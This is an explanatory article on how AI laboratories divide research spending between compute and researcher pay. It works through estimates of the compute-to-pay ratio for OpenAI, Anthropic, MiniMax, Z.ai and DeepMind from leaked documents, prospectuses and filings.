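# Spending on compute versus researchers in AI, and what the ratio says about progress

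## What is being compared, and why forecasters compare it

An AI lab with an extra million dollars for research can spend it on chips or on people. The chips provide computing power, or compute, which the lab needs to train its models and to test ideas for training them better. Researchers come up with those ideas, write the code and decide which results to believe. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, divide budgets in the billions between the two. Forecasters study this split when estimating how fast AI will improve.

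Buying compute mostly means renting hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry. Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending put the general price of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about $2 an hour. At that price, a million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough to run 57 chips continuously for a year. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, says that one 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, from the start of training to evaluation. A million dollars would keep that cluster running for about 20 days.

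Engineers also count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ of them a second, and real workloads reach only a fraction of that. At 30 percent of the peak, a million dollars buys roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for five hundred experiments of 10²¹ FLOP each. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, a flagship model OpenAI released in 2024, took between 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 20 to 90 times what a million dollars buys. Laboratories rarely publish these figures, so outsiders estimate them from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* explains.

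The laboratory could instead use the million dollars to hire two researchers for a year, if each costs $500,000 in salary, benefits and stock (a round figure for illustration). They would share the existing chips with their colleagues, so everyone would have a little less compute. More chips would let the existing staff run more experiments, possibly more than they have time to think about. Which option brings more progress depends on what the laboratory is short of. Outsiders cannot observe that directly, though they can sometimes see what it spends.

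### What researchers do with compute

Researchers typically first test a new idea, such as a different way of filtering the training text, in a small experiment that compares a small model trained with the change to one trained without it. Promising ideas go on to larger trial runs, often called "derisking runs", because a change that helps a small model may do little for a large one. After these trials, the laboratory commits to the final training run, the single run that produces the model it releases. Running the finished model, for customers or for the laboratory's own staff, is called inference.

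The final training run gets most of the public attention but accounts for a small part of research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated its share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 and 22.6 percent for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. These percentages have wide error bars, and the OpenAI total comes from documents for investors that included projections for the last quarter of the year. However, one developer has published its own measurements, so the finding that final runs take a small part of the spending does not depend on these estimates.

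Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million chip-hours behind the Olmo 3 family of models. The final runs used 18 percent of them, and hyperparameter searches (trials of different training settings), failed runs and other experiments used the other 82 percent. At $2 an hour, the final runs cost about $3 million and the whole project almost $17 million, excluding a further 4.9 million hours spent generating data on a different type of chip. Experiments made up 68.5 percent of the chip-hours in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and more than 91 percent in every later stage of refinement. The same team had found a share of only about 50 percent for an earlier, simpler family of models. It attributes the rise to the larger number of stages, since each new stage adds settings and data to test.

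Research compute can therefore grow while final training runs shrink. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes an example. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, given that OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

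### Two routes to a more capable model

A laboratory can make a model more capable by training it with more compute. It can also find methods that get more out of the same compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves. If a new method reaches the old level of capability with a third of the compute, its "compute efficiency gain" is three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as this gain multiplied by the compute actually used. A laboratory that quadruples its training compute and triples its efficiency therefore has twelve times as much effective compute.

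The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because the gain also includes better training data, which may account for most of it. The speed is also very uncertain. The same essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold.

Compute is used both to train models and to run the experiments that produce better methods. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* gives this dual role as a reason for tracking data centre construction. Compute used in a final training run improves one model, whereas a successful experiment improves every later run that adopts its result, including the runs of competitors who hear about it.

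Experiments can start small, but they still need a lot of compute, partly because some methods show their value only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. In one comparison, which Epoch AI reproduces, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A researcher who stopped at the smaller size would have seen about a quarter of the larger gain. This also makes the two routes hard to separate, since some of what looks like a stream of new discoveries may come from using a few old ones at ever larger scale. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the paper's conclusions about frontier models rest on a very long extrapolation.

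There is evidence on the other side. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible on no more than eight H100s. That half may not account for half of the gain, though, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to two scale-dependent changes. Barnett also finds that the compute requirements of the more resource-intensive innovations double every year.

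### The spending ratio and the compute share

Two numbers describe how a laboratory divides its money between research compute and researchers. The spending ratio, R, is research compute spending divided by researcher pay over the same period. The compute share, s, is research compute spending divided by the sum of the two. A laboratory that spends 300 on research compute and 100 on pay has R = 300/100 = 3 and s = 300/400 = 0.75. Either number can be calculated from the other, using s = R/(1 + R). The ratio shows changes more clearly when compute dominates. If R triples from 3 to 9, s only rises from 0.75 to 0.9.

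Here, research compute means all compute used to develop models, including final training runs but not inference for customers. Researcher pay means salary, benefits and stock for research and engineering staff. These definitions are hard to apply to real accounts, and some costs, such as payments to outside suppliers of training data, fit neither category. Papers also define compute differently. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) separates "research compute" from the compute that trains released models, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "compute" to mean only the inference that runs automated researchers. Two papers can therefore give different values for "the compute share" even if they agree on the facts.

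Both numbers are about spending, and spending is price times quantity:

R = (price of a chip-hour × chip-hours) / (average pay × number of researchers)

A change in any of the four terms can change R. The table starts from a hypothetical laboratory with R = 3 and changes one or two terms at a time.

| What happens | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Researchers | Average pay | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
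| Starting point | 150 million | $2 | 200 | $500,000 | 3 |
| The laboratory rents twice as many chips | 300 million | $2 | 200 | $500,000 | 6 |
| Chips become twice as dear | 150 million | $4 | 200 | $500,000 | 6 |
| Average pay halves | 150 million | $2 | 200 | $250,000 | 6 |
| Chip prices halve and chip-hours double | 300 million | $1 | 200 | $500,000 | 3 |

R doubles in three of these cases, but the laboratory can run more experiments in only one of them. In the last row, the laboratory has twice the compute but R is unchanged. A rise in R therefore cannot be read as "more compute per researcher" without checking prices.

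Even chip-hours are an imperfect measure of quantity, because chips improve. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold a year after accounting for more efficient hardware. Denain and Wu point out that chips also tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP.

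The same problem arises for research budgets as a whole. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the growth of research effort as the growth of total research spending minus the growth of input prices. It also notes that no ready-made price index suits AI research, where compute prices fall quickly and wages do not.

### What forecasters want to learn from it

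Cunningham and colleagues list how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns that laboratories could clear up by publishing data. Forecasters want this breakdown to explain past progress, to judge whether inputs can keep growing, and to estimate what happens if AI takes over the research labour.

To explain past progress in AI, forecasters have to divide the credit between compute and researchers. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), for example, tries to account for five decades of AI research output with just two inputs, computing resources and labour. Spending data offer another way to weigh the two. If a laboratory moves money between chips and people until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research, its spending shares indicate how strongly research effort responds to each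 input. If compute's share, s, is 0.75, one percent more compute would add about 0.75 percent to research effort, and one percent more labour about 0.25 percent. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used compute's share of research spending in a formula of this kind. The inference assumes that the laboratory allocates its money well. If it does not, the shares still reflect what its managers believe about the value of chips and people, but that is weaker evidence. Forecasters who use the shares this way should also exclude final training runs from the compute figure, since the main purpose of those runs is to apply known methods.

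Whether compute spending can keep growing depends partly on its share of the budget. To quadruple its compute spending, a laboratory that spends 100 on compute and 300 on pay has to raise its total budget from 400 to 700, while one that spends 300 on compute and 100 on pay has to raise it from 400 to 1,300. When compute is a small part of the budget, spending on it can grow much faster than the total. Once it is nearly all of the budget, the two must grow at almost the same rate, and further growth depends on revenue, investors and the price of chips. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure had already reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

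The remaining question is how much faster research would go if AI systems could do the work of ten times the present research staff while the number of chips for experiments stayed the same. The accounts contain no precedent for this. Whitfill and Wu set out two possibilities. Research might go ten times faster if extra thinking could make up for the missing chips, because better-designed and better-chosen experiments waste less compute. Or it might hardly speed up at all if ideas still needed testing in large, expensive runs, because most of the new ideas would have to wait for chips. The compute share alone cannot settle this, because it describes how research responds to small changes around the present mix of inputs, not to a tenfold increase in labour. Forecasters therefore also need to know how easily one input can replace the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

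AI labour also complicates the ratio, because a laboratory pays for it by buying inference. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. If an agent does work that the laboratory would otherwise have hired someone to do, spending shifts from pay to compute, and R rises even if the laboratory runs no additional experiments.

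## How to calculate the ratio for a laboratory

Calculating R requires a laboratory's research compute spending and researcher pay, but hardly any laboratory publishes either. Companies' annual accounts group costs under headings such as "research and development" and "cost of revenue", each of which combines compute and staff costs. Journalists sometimes obtain a compute or salary figure from documents for investors, but the two rarely cover the same activities. Analysts therefore have to split up the reported costs and recombine them, and their choices can change R several-fold. For OpenAI in 2024, the published figures can give any value of R from about 1 to about 12.

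### Separating research from serving customers

Laboratories run research and customer traffic on the same chips, so calculating the ratio requires dividing the compute bill between them. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in the filing for its stock market listing and does not disclose how it divides the cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The outlet started with a compute bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and subtracted $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion for free users, which left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

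This remainder contains everything not classified elsewhere. It includes the compute that runs Claude for Anthropic's own staff, whether they are researchers using coding agents or salespeople drafting emails.

Inference for free users is the hardest compute cost to count, because a company may book it under marketing. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, suspect that OpenAI did so. They found one press report that put its 2024 sales and marketing costs at $300 million and another that implied more than $1 billion. The larger figure makes sense if it includes inference for free users. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, later reported $1.11 billion from leaked audited accounts, which he says the Financial Times has verified. His figure fits this explanation but does not prove it.

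Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent around $4 billion serving free users in 2025, or 40 to 50 percent of its inference spending. An analyst who subtracted only the cost of serving paying customers from OpenAI's total compute bill would mistakenly count that $4 billion as research.

### Rent, depreciation or purchase price

If a laboratory rents its chips, its compute cost is the rent for the year. If it owns them, the cost can be either capital expenditure, which is what it paid for chips during the year, or depreciation, which spreads the purchase price over the years the chips are useful.

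Suppose a laboratory pays its researchers $100 million a year. At the start of the first year, it buys chips for $300 million, uses them for research for three years, and then scraps them. Power and housing for the chips cost another $20 million a year. A cloud provider would have charged $150 million a year for the same capacity. The table gives R under each method.

| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | All three years |
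|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure plus running costs | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Depreciation plus running costs | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cloud rent | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If R is calculated from capital expenditure, it collapses after the first year, even though the laboratory has the same chips and the same people throughout. This error cancels out over the life of the chips, but not in a fast-growing laboratory, which keeps buying more. If its purchases double every year and chips last three years, capital expenditure is about 1.7 times depreciation every year, so R is always too high.

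Depreciation depends on a guess about how long the chips will last. If the laboratory in the example spread the cost over six years instead of three, the yearly charge would halve and R would fall from 1.2 to 0.7. Cloud rent avoids this guess. It also reflects what the chips are worth now, so it better measures what a laboratory gives up by using a chip-hour for research. However, it includes the provider's profit, so a laboratory that rents will have a higher R than one that owns identical chips. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI are cloud rent, so comparing them with figures for a company that builds its own data centres, such as Google, would need an adjustment.

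Announced contracts are a poor substitute for any of these methods. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were about $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, almost thirty times its compute bill for the preceding six months, but the payments run into the 2030s. Anthropic records the expense "as compute becomes available to us", and a calculation of R should use the same timing.

### Matching the periods

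Compute spending can more than double in a year, so R can be distorted if the compute and pay figures cover periods even a few months apart. Sevilla and colleagues assume that OpenAI's research and development spending grew 2.3-fold a year, about as fast as its research compute. If pay also grew at that rate, dividing one year's compute spending by pay for a year that ended six months earlier would overstate R by about 50 percent.

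Estimating a laboratory's total pay for a period requires its average headcount over that period. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in the middle of 2025 and 4,000 at the end, so Sevilla and colleagues used an average of 3,500 for the months in between. Using the year-end count would have overstated pay for those months by 14 percent.

A laboratory spends most of the money for a model launched in January during the previous year. An analyst who works from a list of released models therefore has to date the spending earlier than the release, and one who works from financial accounts has to check whether the company has spread a cost over several years.

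### Deciding who counts as a researcher

R includes only the pay of the people who develop new models. A company's payroll also covers salespeople, lawyers, customer support and the engineers who keep the product running, and outsiders rarely see a breakdown.

Sevilla and colleagues had to make this division for OpenAI to find out whether GPT-5 had earned back its development cost. They took an average base salary of $310,000 from H-1B filings, the applications that American employers make for skilled foreign workers, and added 40 percent for benefits. For 3,500 employees, that comes to about $1.5 billion a year. They added the $6 billion in stock that OpenAI awarded in 2025, then assigned 40 percent of staff cost to running products and 60 percent to research and development.

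GPT-5 was the flagship model for 127 days, from August to December 2025. The staff who ran the products during that time cost about $0.2 billion in salaries and benefits and $1 billion in stock. For all of 2025, research compute came to $8.3 billion and the research payroll to $4.6 billion, so R, the ratio of compute to payroll, would be about 1.8.

The 60/40 split does not come from any data about staff. Sevilla and colleagues took it from their estimate of how OpenAI divides its compute, and they call it a best guess. It may be a reasonable one for profits, but it is a poor basis for R. If a laboratory devotes the same fraction of its compute and of its payroll to research, the fraction cancels:

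R = (0.6 × all compute) / (0.6 × all pay) = all compute / all pay

The result is the ratio for the company as a whole. It cannot show whether research uses more compute per dollar of pay than the rest of the business does, because the method assumes it does not.

The inference and staff percentages also no longer match. Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of OpenAI's 2025 inference spending in March 2026, and it is now about $8.8 billion. That is slightly more than half of combined spending on inference and research, but they still assign only 40 percent of staff cost to running products. Splitting staff cost evenly would lower research pay to $3.8 billion and raise R to 2.2. Their totals also look too low. They estimate research and development costs of $15 billion for 2025, but Zitron reports an audited figure of $19.18 billion, including $10.59 billion in payments to Microsoft.

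### Valuing stock

At the leading AI companies, employees can receive far more in stock than in salary, and the value of that stock changes with every funding round. Suppose a laboratory grants a researcher stock worth $1 million, which she earns over four years. The laboratory will usually record an expense of $250,000 a year, based on the stock's value on the day of the grant. If investors then triple the laboratory's valuation, she earns stock worth $750,000 a year, but the recorded expense stays at $250,000.

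An analyst could count stock compensation at its recorded expense, at its current value, or not at all. Leaving it out makes sense for judging whether a laboratory can afford more chips, because stock takes no cash from the compute budget. But an analyst studying how a laboratory chooses between chips and researchers should count it, because the laboratory has to offer the whole package to hire another researcher, and existing shareholders give up part of the company to pay for the stock. The best figure is then the value of new grants at current prices, excluding gains on old grants, which make employees richer without adding any research. Companies seldom publish the value of new grants, so analysts usually have to use the recorded expense instead.

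The Information reported that OpenAI told investors its stock-based compensation had risen more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, or 119 percent of revenue. Estimates per person are much rougher. Raines puts the average for the first six months of 2024 between $400,000 and $2,000,000 in *OpenAI is in the business of making OpenAI employees rich*.

### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's figures for 2024 are good enough for a worked example. The compute figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. The Information and the New York Times described the documents, and Epoch AI collected their reports, which list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for "research compute". The salary figure is $700 million, excluding stock. It also comes from The Information, as cited in a note in Sevilla and colleagues' article.

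Dividing the item labelled research compute by salaries gives the lowest ratio that leaves stock out:

R = 1.0 / 0.7 ≈ 1.4

This leaves out the $3 billion for training, which also belongs in R. No outsider knows how OpenAI separates training from research, so Epoch AI adds the two amounts together.

The $1 billion needs a correction too, because OpenAI spread its research compute over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumes that this means two years. If OpenAI recorded half of the year's spending in 2024 and left the other half for 2025, it actually spent $2 billion. With the $3 billion for training, research compute comes to $5 billion:

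R = 5.0 / 0.7 ≈ 7.1

The doubling is uncertain. If part of the $1 billion was left over from spending in 2023, the true figure for 2024 was below $2 billion. If OpenAI used three years instead of two, the figure could have been as high as $3 billion. Total research compute would then be between $4 billion and $6 billion, and R between 5.7 and 8.6.

Stock has a larger effect than any of this. Adding $4.4 billion of stock to salaries brings total pay to $5.1 billion, slightly more than research compute, and R falls to about 1. Fortune (2024), citing documents seen by the New York Times, described computing power as OpenAI's biggest cost, but the article was about a forecast loss of $5 billion that excluded stock.

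However, the $5.1 billion covers pay for the whole company, so the table adds two rows that count only 60 percent of it as research pay, the share that Sevilla and colleagues use for 2025.

| Research compute | Pay | R | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (narrow item only) | $0.7 billion (all salaries) | 1.4 | 0.59 |
| $5 billion | $0.7 billion (all salaries) | 7.1 | 0.88 |
| $5 billion | $0.42 billion (60% of salaries) | 11.9 | 0.92 |
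| $5 billion | $5.1 billion (all salaries and stock) | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| $5 billion | $3.1 billion (60% of salaries and stock) | 1.6 | 0.62 |

The last row comes closest to the definition of R, and the audited accounts that Zitron describes offer a way to test it. They put OpenAI's total costs in 2024 at $12.48 billion. Sevilla and colleagues' note lists salaries, $2.4 billion for inference and hosting, $0.6 billion for administration and $0.3 billion for marketing. Adding training and research compute as OpenAI recorded them, and $4.4 billion in stock pay, brings the total to $12.4 billion. The close match is partly luck, since some of the figures were projections and the list omits purchased data. But it suggests that the audited total includes stock pay and that $4.4 billion is about the right amount.

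The accounts also set a lower limit on R. OpenAI's research and development costs, including compute and pay, were $7.81 billion. If $5 billion of this was compute, at most $2.8 billion went to researchers, data and everything else, so R was at least 1.8. If OpenAI counted only $1 billion of its narrowly defined research compute in the 2024 accounts, up to $3.8 billion went to those other costs, and R was at least 1.3.

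The upper limit of R depends on researchers' share of total pay. With stock included, R would reach 7 only if researchers received just 14 percent of all pay, which is hard to believe of a company competing so fiercely for them. If they received at least 40 percent, R was no higher than 2.5. A range of 1.3 to 2.5 is about as precise as these sources allow.

### Scaling up from final training runs

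Many laboratories don't disclose their total spending on research compute, but they publish enough about their models for outsiders to estimate the cost of the final training runs. If the share of the total that typically goes to those runs is known, dividing their cost by that share gives an estimate of the total. The shares that Denain and Wu found imply that the total is about ten times the cost of the final runs at OpenAI, four times at MiniMax and eight times at Z.ai. The reliability of these multipliers depends on how the study derived them.

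Denain and Wu took total spending on research compute from the $5 billion estimate for OpenAI and from the share prospectuses of the two Chinese companies, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They added up the cost of the final training runs for each company's released models. Because laboratories pay for a model before they release it, they counted models released in a period that started and ended one quarter later than the spending period.

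| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Models released | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January to December 2024 | $5 billion | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | January to December 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

For most models, they had an estimate of training compute in FLOP and had to turn it into money:

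Cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The first part of the formula gives the number of chip-hours. Peak speed is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that a training run achieves. Denain and Wu put utilisation between 15 and 35 percent for pretraining, and the price of a chip-hour between $1.50 and $3. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25 percent utilisation and $2 an hour would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. The same run would cost $1.2 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and $5.6 million at 15 percent and $3.

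To reflect this uncertainty in the result, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. In each round they used the same utilisation and price for all models. This is sensible, because separate draws would have let errors cancel out across models and made the total look more certain than it is.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the largest OpenAI model in the sample, from the hardware instead. It assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The middle of these ranges, at about $2 an hour per H100, gives roughly $390 million. All of OpenAI's final runs came to about $500 million, so the 9.6 percent depends mostly on this model.

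MiniMax's share has a similar weakness. Its video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, or 4 to 36 percent of the company's spending on research compute. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

The totals also have problems. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI uses a figure from MiniMax's prospectus, $142 million, for research compute in the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Wu give $141 million for those nine months plus the last quarter of 2024. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on research compute in that quarter. If the nine-month figure is correct, the total for the full twelve months was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company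 owns, so its true share is probably lower too.

An inconsistency in the article could have the opposite effect. The main text gives a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, but the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. The middle of the lower range is about a third of the middle of the higher one, so using it would roughly triple the cost of that stage.

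None of these problems is likely to turn a small share into a majority, but they could easily change a multiplier from four to eight. Knowing whether a company is at the frontier doesn't help much in choosing a multiplier. Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

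### Costing one model at a time

Before company accounts became available, researchers mostly estimated the cost of individual models. The best-known study of this kind is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues. They estimated which chips a developer had used and for how long, then added the chips' depreciation during training to the cost of energy. They also calculated what the same chip-hours would have cost at cloud rental rates. For GPT-4, the first method gave about $40 million and the second roughly twice as much.

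"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates the cost of developing GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, including staff pay (with stock). Hardware made up roughly half to two thirds of the cost, staff 30 to 50 percent, and energy only a few percent. Dividing hardware and energy costs by staff costs gives a ratio R of between 1 and about 2.4.

These values are for individual projects from 2020 to 2023, not whole companies. Cottier and colleagues accounted for experiments by multiplying the cost of the final run by a small factor, but OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests a factor of ten. Counting costs by model also leaves out the people and chips working on ideas that never reach a released model. This lowers both the compute and researcher spending in the ratio, so R for a project can be higher or lower than R for the laboratory.

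Attributing research to a particular model has become harder since then. Sevilla and colleagues found no clean way to do this for GPT-5, which drew on earlier reasoning models such as o1 and o3, and on experiments whose results may also be used in later models. They instead counted everything OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before the release, about $5 billion, and called the calculation illustrative. Calculating R for a company over a year avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide which model an experiment was for.

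### A checklist for published ratios

A reader who comes across a ratio of compute to researcher spending can test it with a few questions.

- Does the compute figure include final training runs and failed experiments? A narrow "research" item can make R several times too low.
- Has the analyst removed inference for free users as well as for paying customers? If not, R is too high.
- Is the compute cost rent, depreciation or capital expenditure? Capital expenditure overstates R whenever a laboratory is expanding quickly.
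- Do compute and pay cover the same months, and are any of those months projections?
- Whose pay is it? Counting the whole company makes R too low, and an assumed percentage for research staff needs evidence about staff.
- Does pay include stock, and at what value? For OpenAI in 2024, this choice alone changed R by a factor of seven.
- Can the figures be traced to accounts or a prospectus? Several articles may repeat one leaked document, and their agreement then adds nothing.

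## What laboratories have spent, 2014 to 2026

Laboratories spent more on people than on compute in the oldest usable accounts, which date from before large language models, but more on compute in every set of accounts since 2023. The figures come from tax returns, company accounts, listing documents and leaks, and few match the definition of R exactly. When a company discloses its spending on either compute or pay but not both, its total costs still set an upper limit on the undisclosed figure, because the two together cannot exceed the total.

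### DeepMind and OpenAI before ChatGPT

OpenAI started as an American nonprofit, so it had to make its tax returns public. According to its 2016 return, which the New York Times described in 2018, OpenAI spent about $11 million that year, including more than $7 million on salaries and benefits. That left less than $4 million for compute and everything else, so the ratio of compute to pay was below 0.6. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its costs. Pay was almost certainly still the larger item, since it had already passed $7 million in 2016 and the staff was growing.

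DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, files accounts in the UK. In 2018 its staff and related costs were about £400 million, out of total costs of about £570 million. Compute was part of the remaining £175 million or so, so the ratio of compute to staff costs was about 0.4 or less. DeepMind used Google's chips, and Google may not have charged full price for them. But Google would have had to undercharge by more than £220 million that year for compute to have matched staff costs.

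Neither laboratory had a mass-market product at the time, so nearly all of this compute went to research.

### Two Chinese prospectuses

MiniMax and Z.ai come closest to disclosing their ratio of research compute to staff spending. Epoch AI took the figures from the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, a ratio of 3.0. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year, a ratio of 2.5.

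MiniMax spent only $38 million on compute to serve customers, and Z.ai only $9 million. Mistakes in separating research compute from serving compute, which can be large for OpenAI, therefore matter little for these two companies.

The staff figures cover everyone on the payroll. If researchers and engineers received 60 to 80 percent of the pay, R was 3.7 to 4.9 at MiniMax and 3.2 to 4.2 at Z.ai. Neither range is a good guide to how many chips each researcher had, because engineers in China usually cost less than engineers in San Francisco.

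Z.ai's figure also covers only six months of fast growth. Denain and Wu put its research compute at $216 million for the twelve months to June 2025. If both figures use the same definition, Z.ai spent only $33 million in the second half of 2024 and more than five times as much in the next six months. Its payroll probably didn't grow that quickly. If pay in the second half of 2024 was between half and all of the $72 million for the first half of 2025, the ratio of compute to pay for the full twelve months was between 1.5 and 2.0.

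### Anthropic's compute bill

The most detailed record of a frontier laboratory's spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October 2026. Companies file an S-1 before selling shares to the public in the United States. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added figures for the third quarter. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

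Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. In 2025 it spent $7.33 billion, about three times the 2024 figure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. It spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

These amounts include the compute that serves customers, but they still show that compute had overtaken pay by 2023. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $41 million and an operating loss of $551 million for that year, so Anthropic's operating costs were $592 million. Subtracting compute leaves $159 million for staff and everything else, so the company spent at least 2.7 times as much on compute as on people. Research compute alone could have been smaller than pay only if Anthropic spent more than $274 million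 running Claude for users, over six times its revenue.

The same calculation for 2025 gives operating costs of $12.65 billion, of which compute was 58 percent. Those costs include a one-off $1.5 billion to settle the Bartz copyright lawsuit. Without the settlement, compute was 66 percent of costs, and staff and everything else cost $3.8 billion, so spending on compute was at least 1.9 times total pay.

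### Research compute and total compute moved differently

Compute fell from 71 percent of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2025 to 53 percent in the first half of 2026. Research compute hardly changed as a share of costs, so the fall doesn't by itself indicate a shift in spending from chips to people. The table shows shares of operating costs, combining the compute totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) with Tom's Hardware's estimates of how the compute was used.

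| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operating costs | $3.30 billion | $16.98 billion | 5.1-fold |
| All compute | $2.33 billion (71%) | $8.95 billion (53%) | 3.8-fold |
| Compute for paying and free users | $1.14 billion (34%) | $3.02 billion (18%) | 2.7-fold |
| Compute for research and internal use | $1.20 billion (36%) | $5.93 billion (35%) | 4.9-fold |
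| Everything except compute | $0.97 billion (29%) | $8.03 billion (47%) | 8.3-fold |

Almost all of the fall in compute's share of total costs came from compute for customers. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the year, but the cost of serving users grew less than threefold. Its sales and marketing costs rose sixteenfold, largely because it pays a share of its sales to the cloud platforms that resell Claude. Those payments reduce compute's share by raising total costs, but they are unrelated to how the company divides its research budget.

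Tom's Hardware found that research and development expenses also grew about fivefold. These expenses include both research compute and researcher pay. If compute grew at the same rate as the total, its share of research spending stayed about the same, and R probably did too.

The fivefold growth in research compute is an estimate because it depends on how much compute went to free users. Tom's Hardware subtracted the most that free access could have cost, $119 million in the first period and $640 million in the second. Subtracting nothing in either period gives almost the same growth. Subtracting the maximum in one period and nothing in the other gives growth of 4.5-fold to 5.5-fold. So R could have risen or fallen modestly, but a large change is unlikely.

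Press reports give no dollar figure for research and development, but subtracting other costs gives an upper limit. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and partner fees and marketing cost about 19 percent of revenue, or $3.1 billion. That leaves at most $11.5 billion for research and development, so compute probably made up at least half of that spending.

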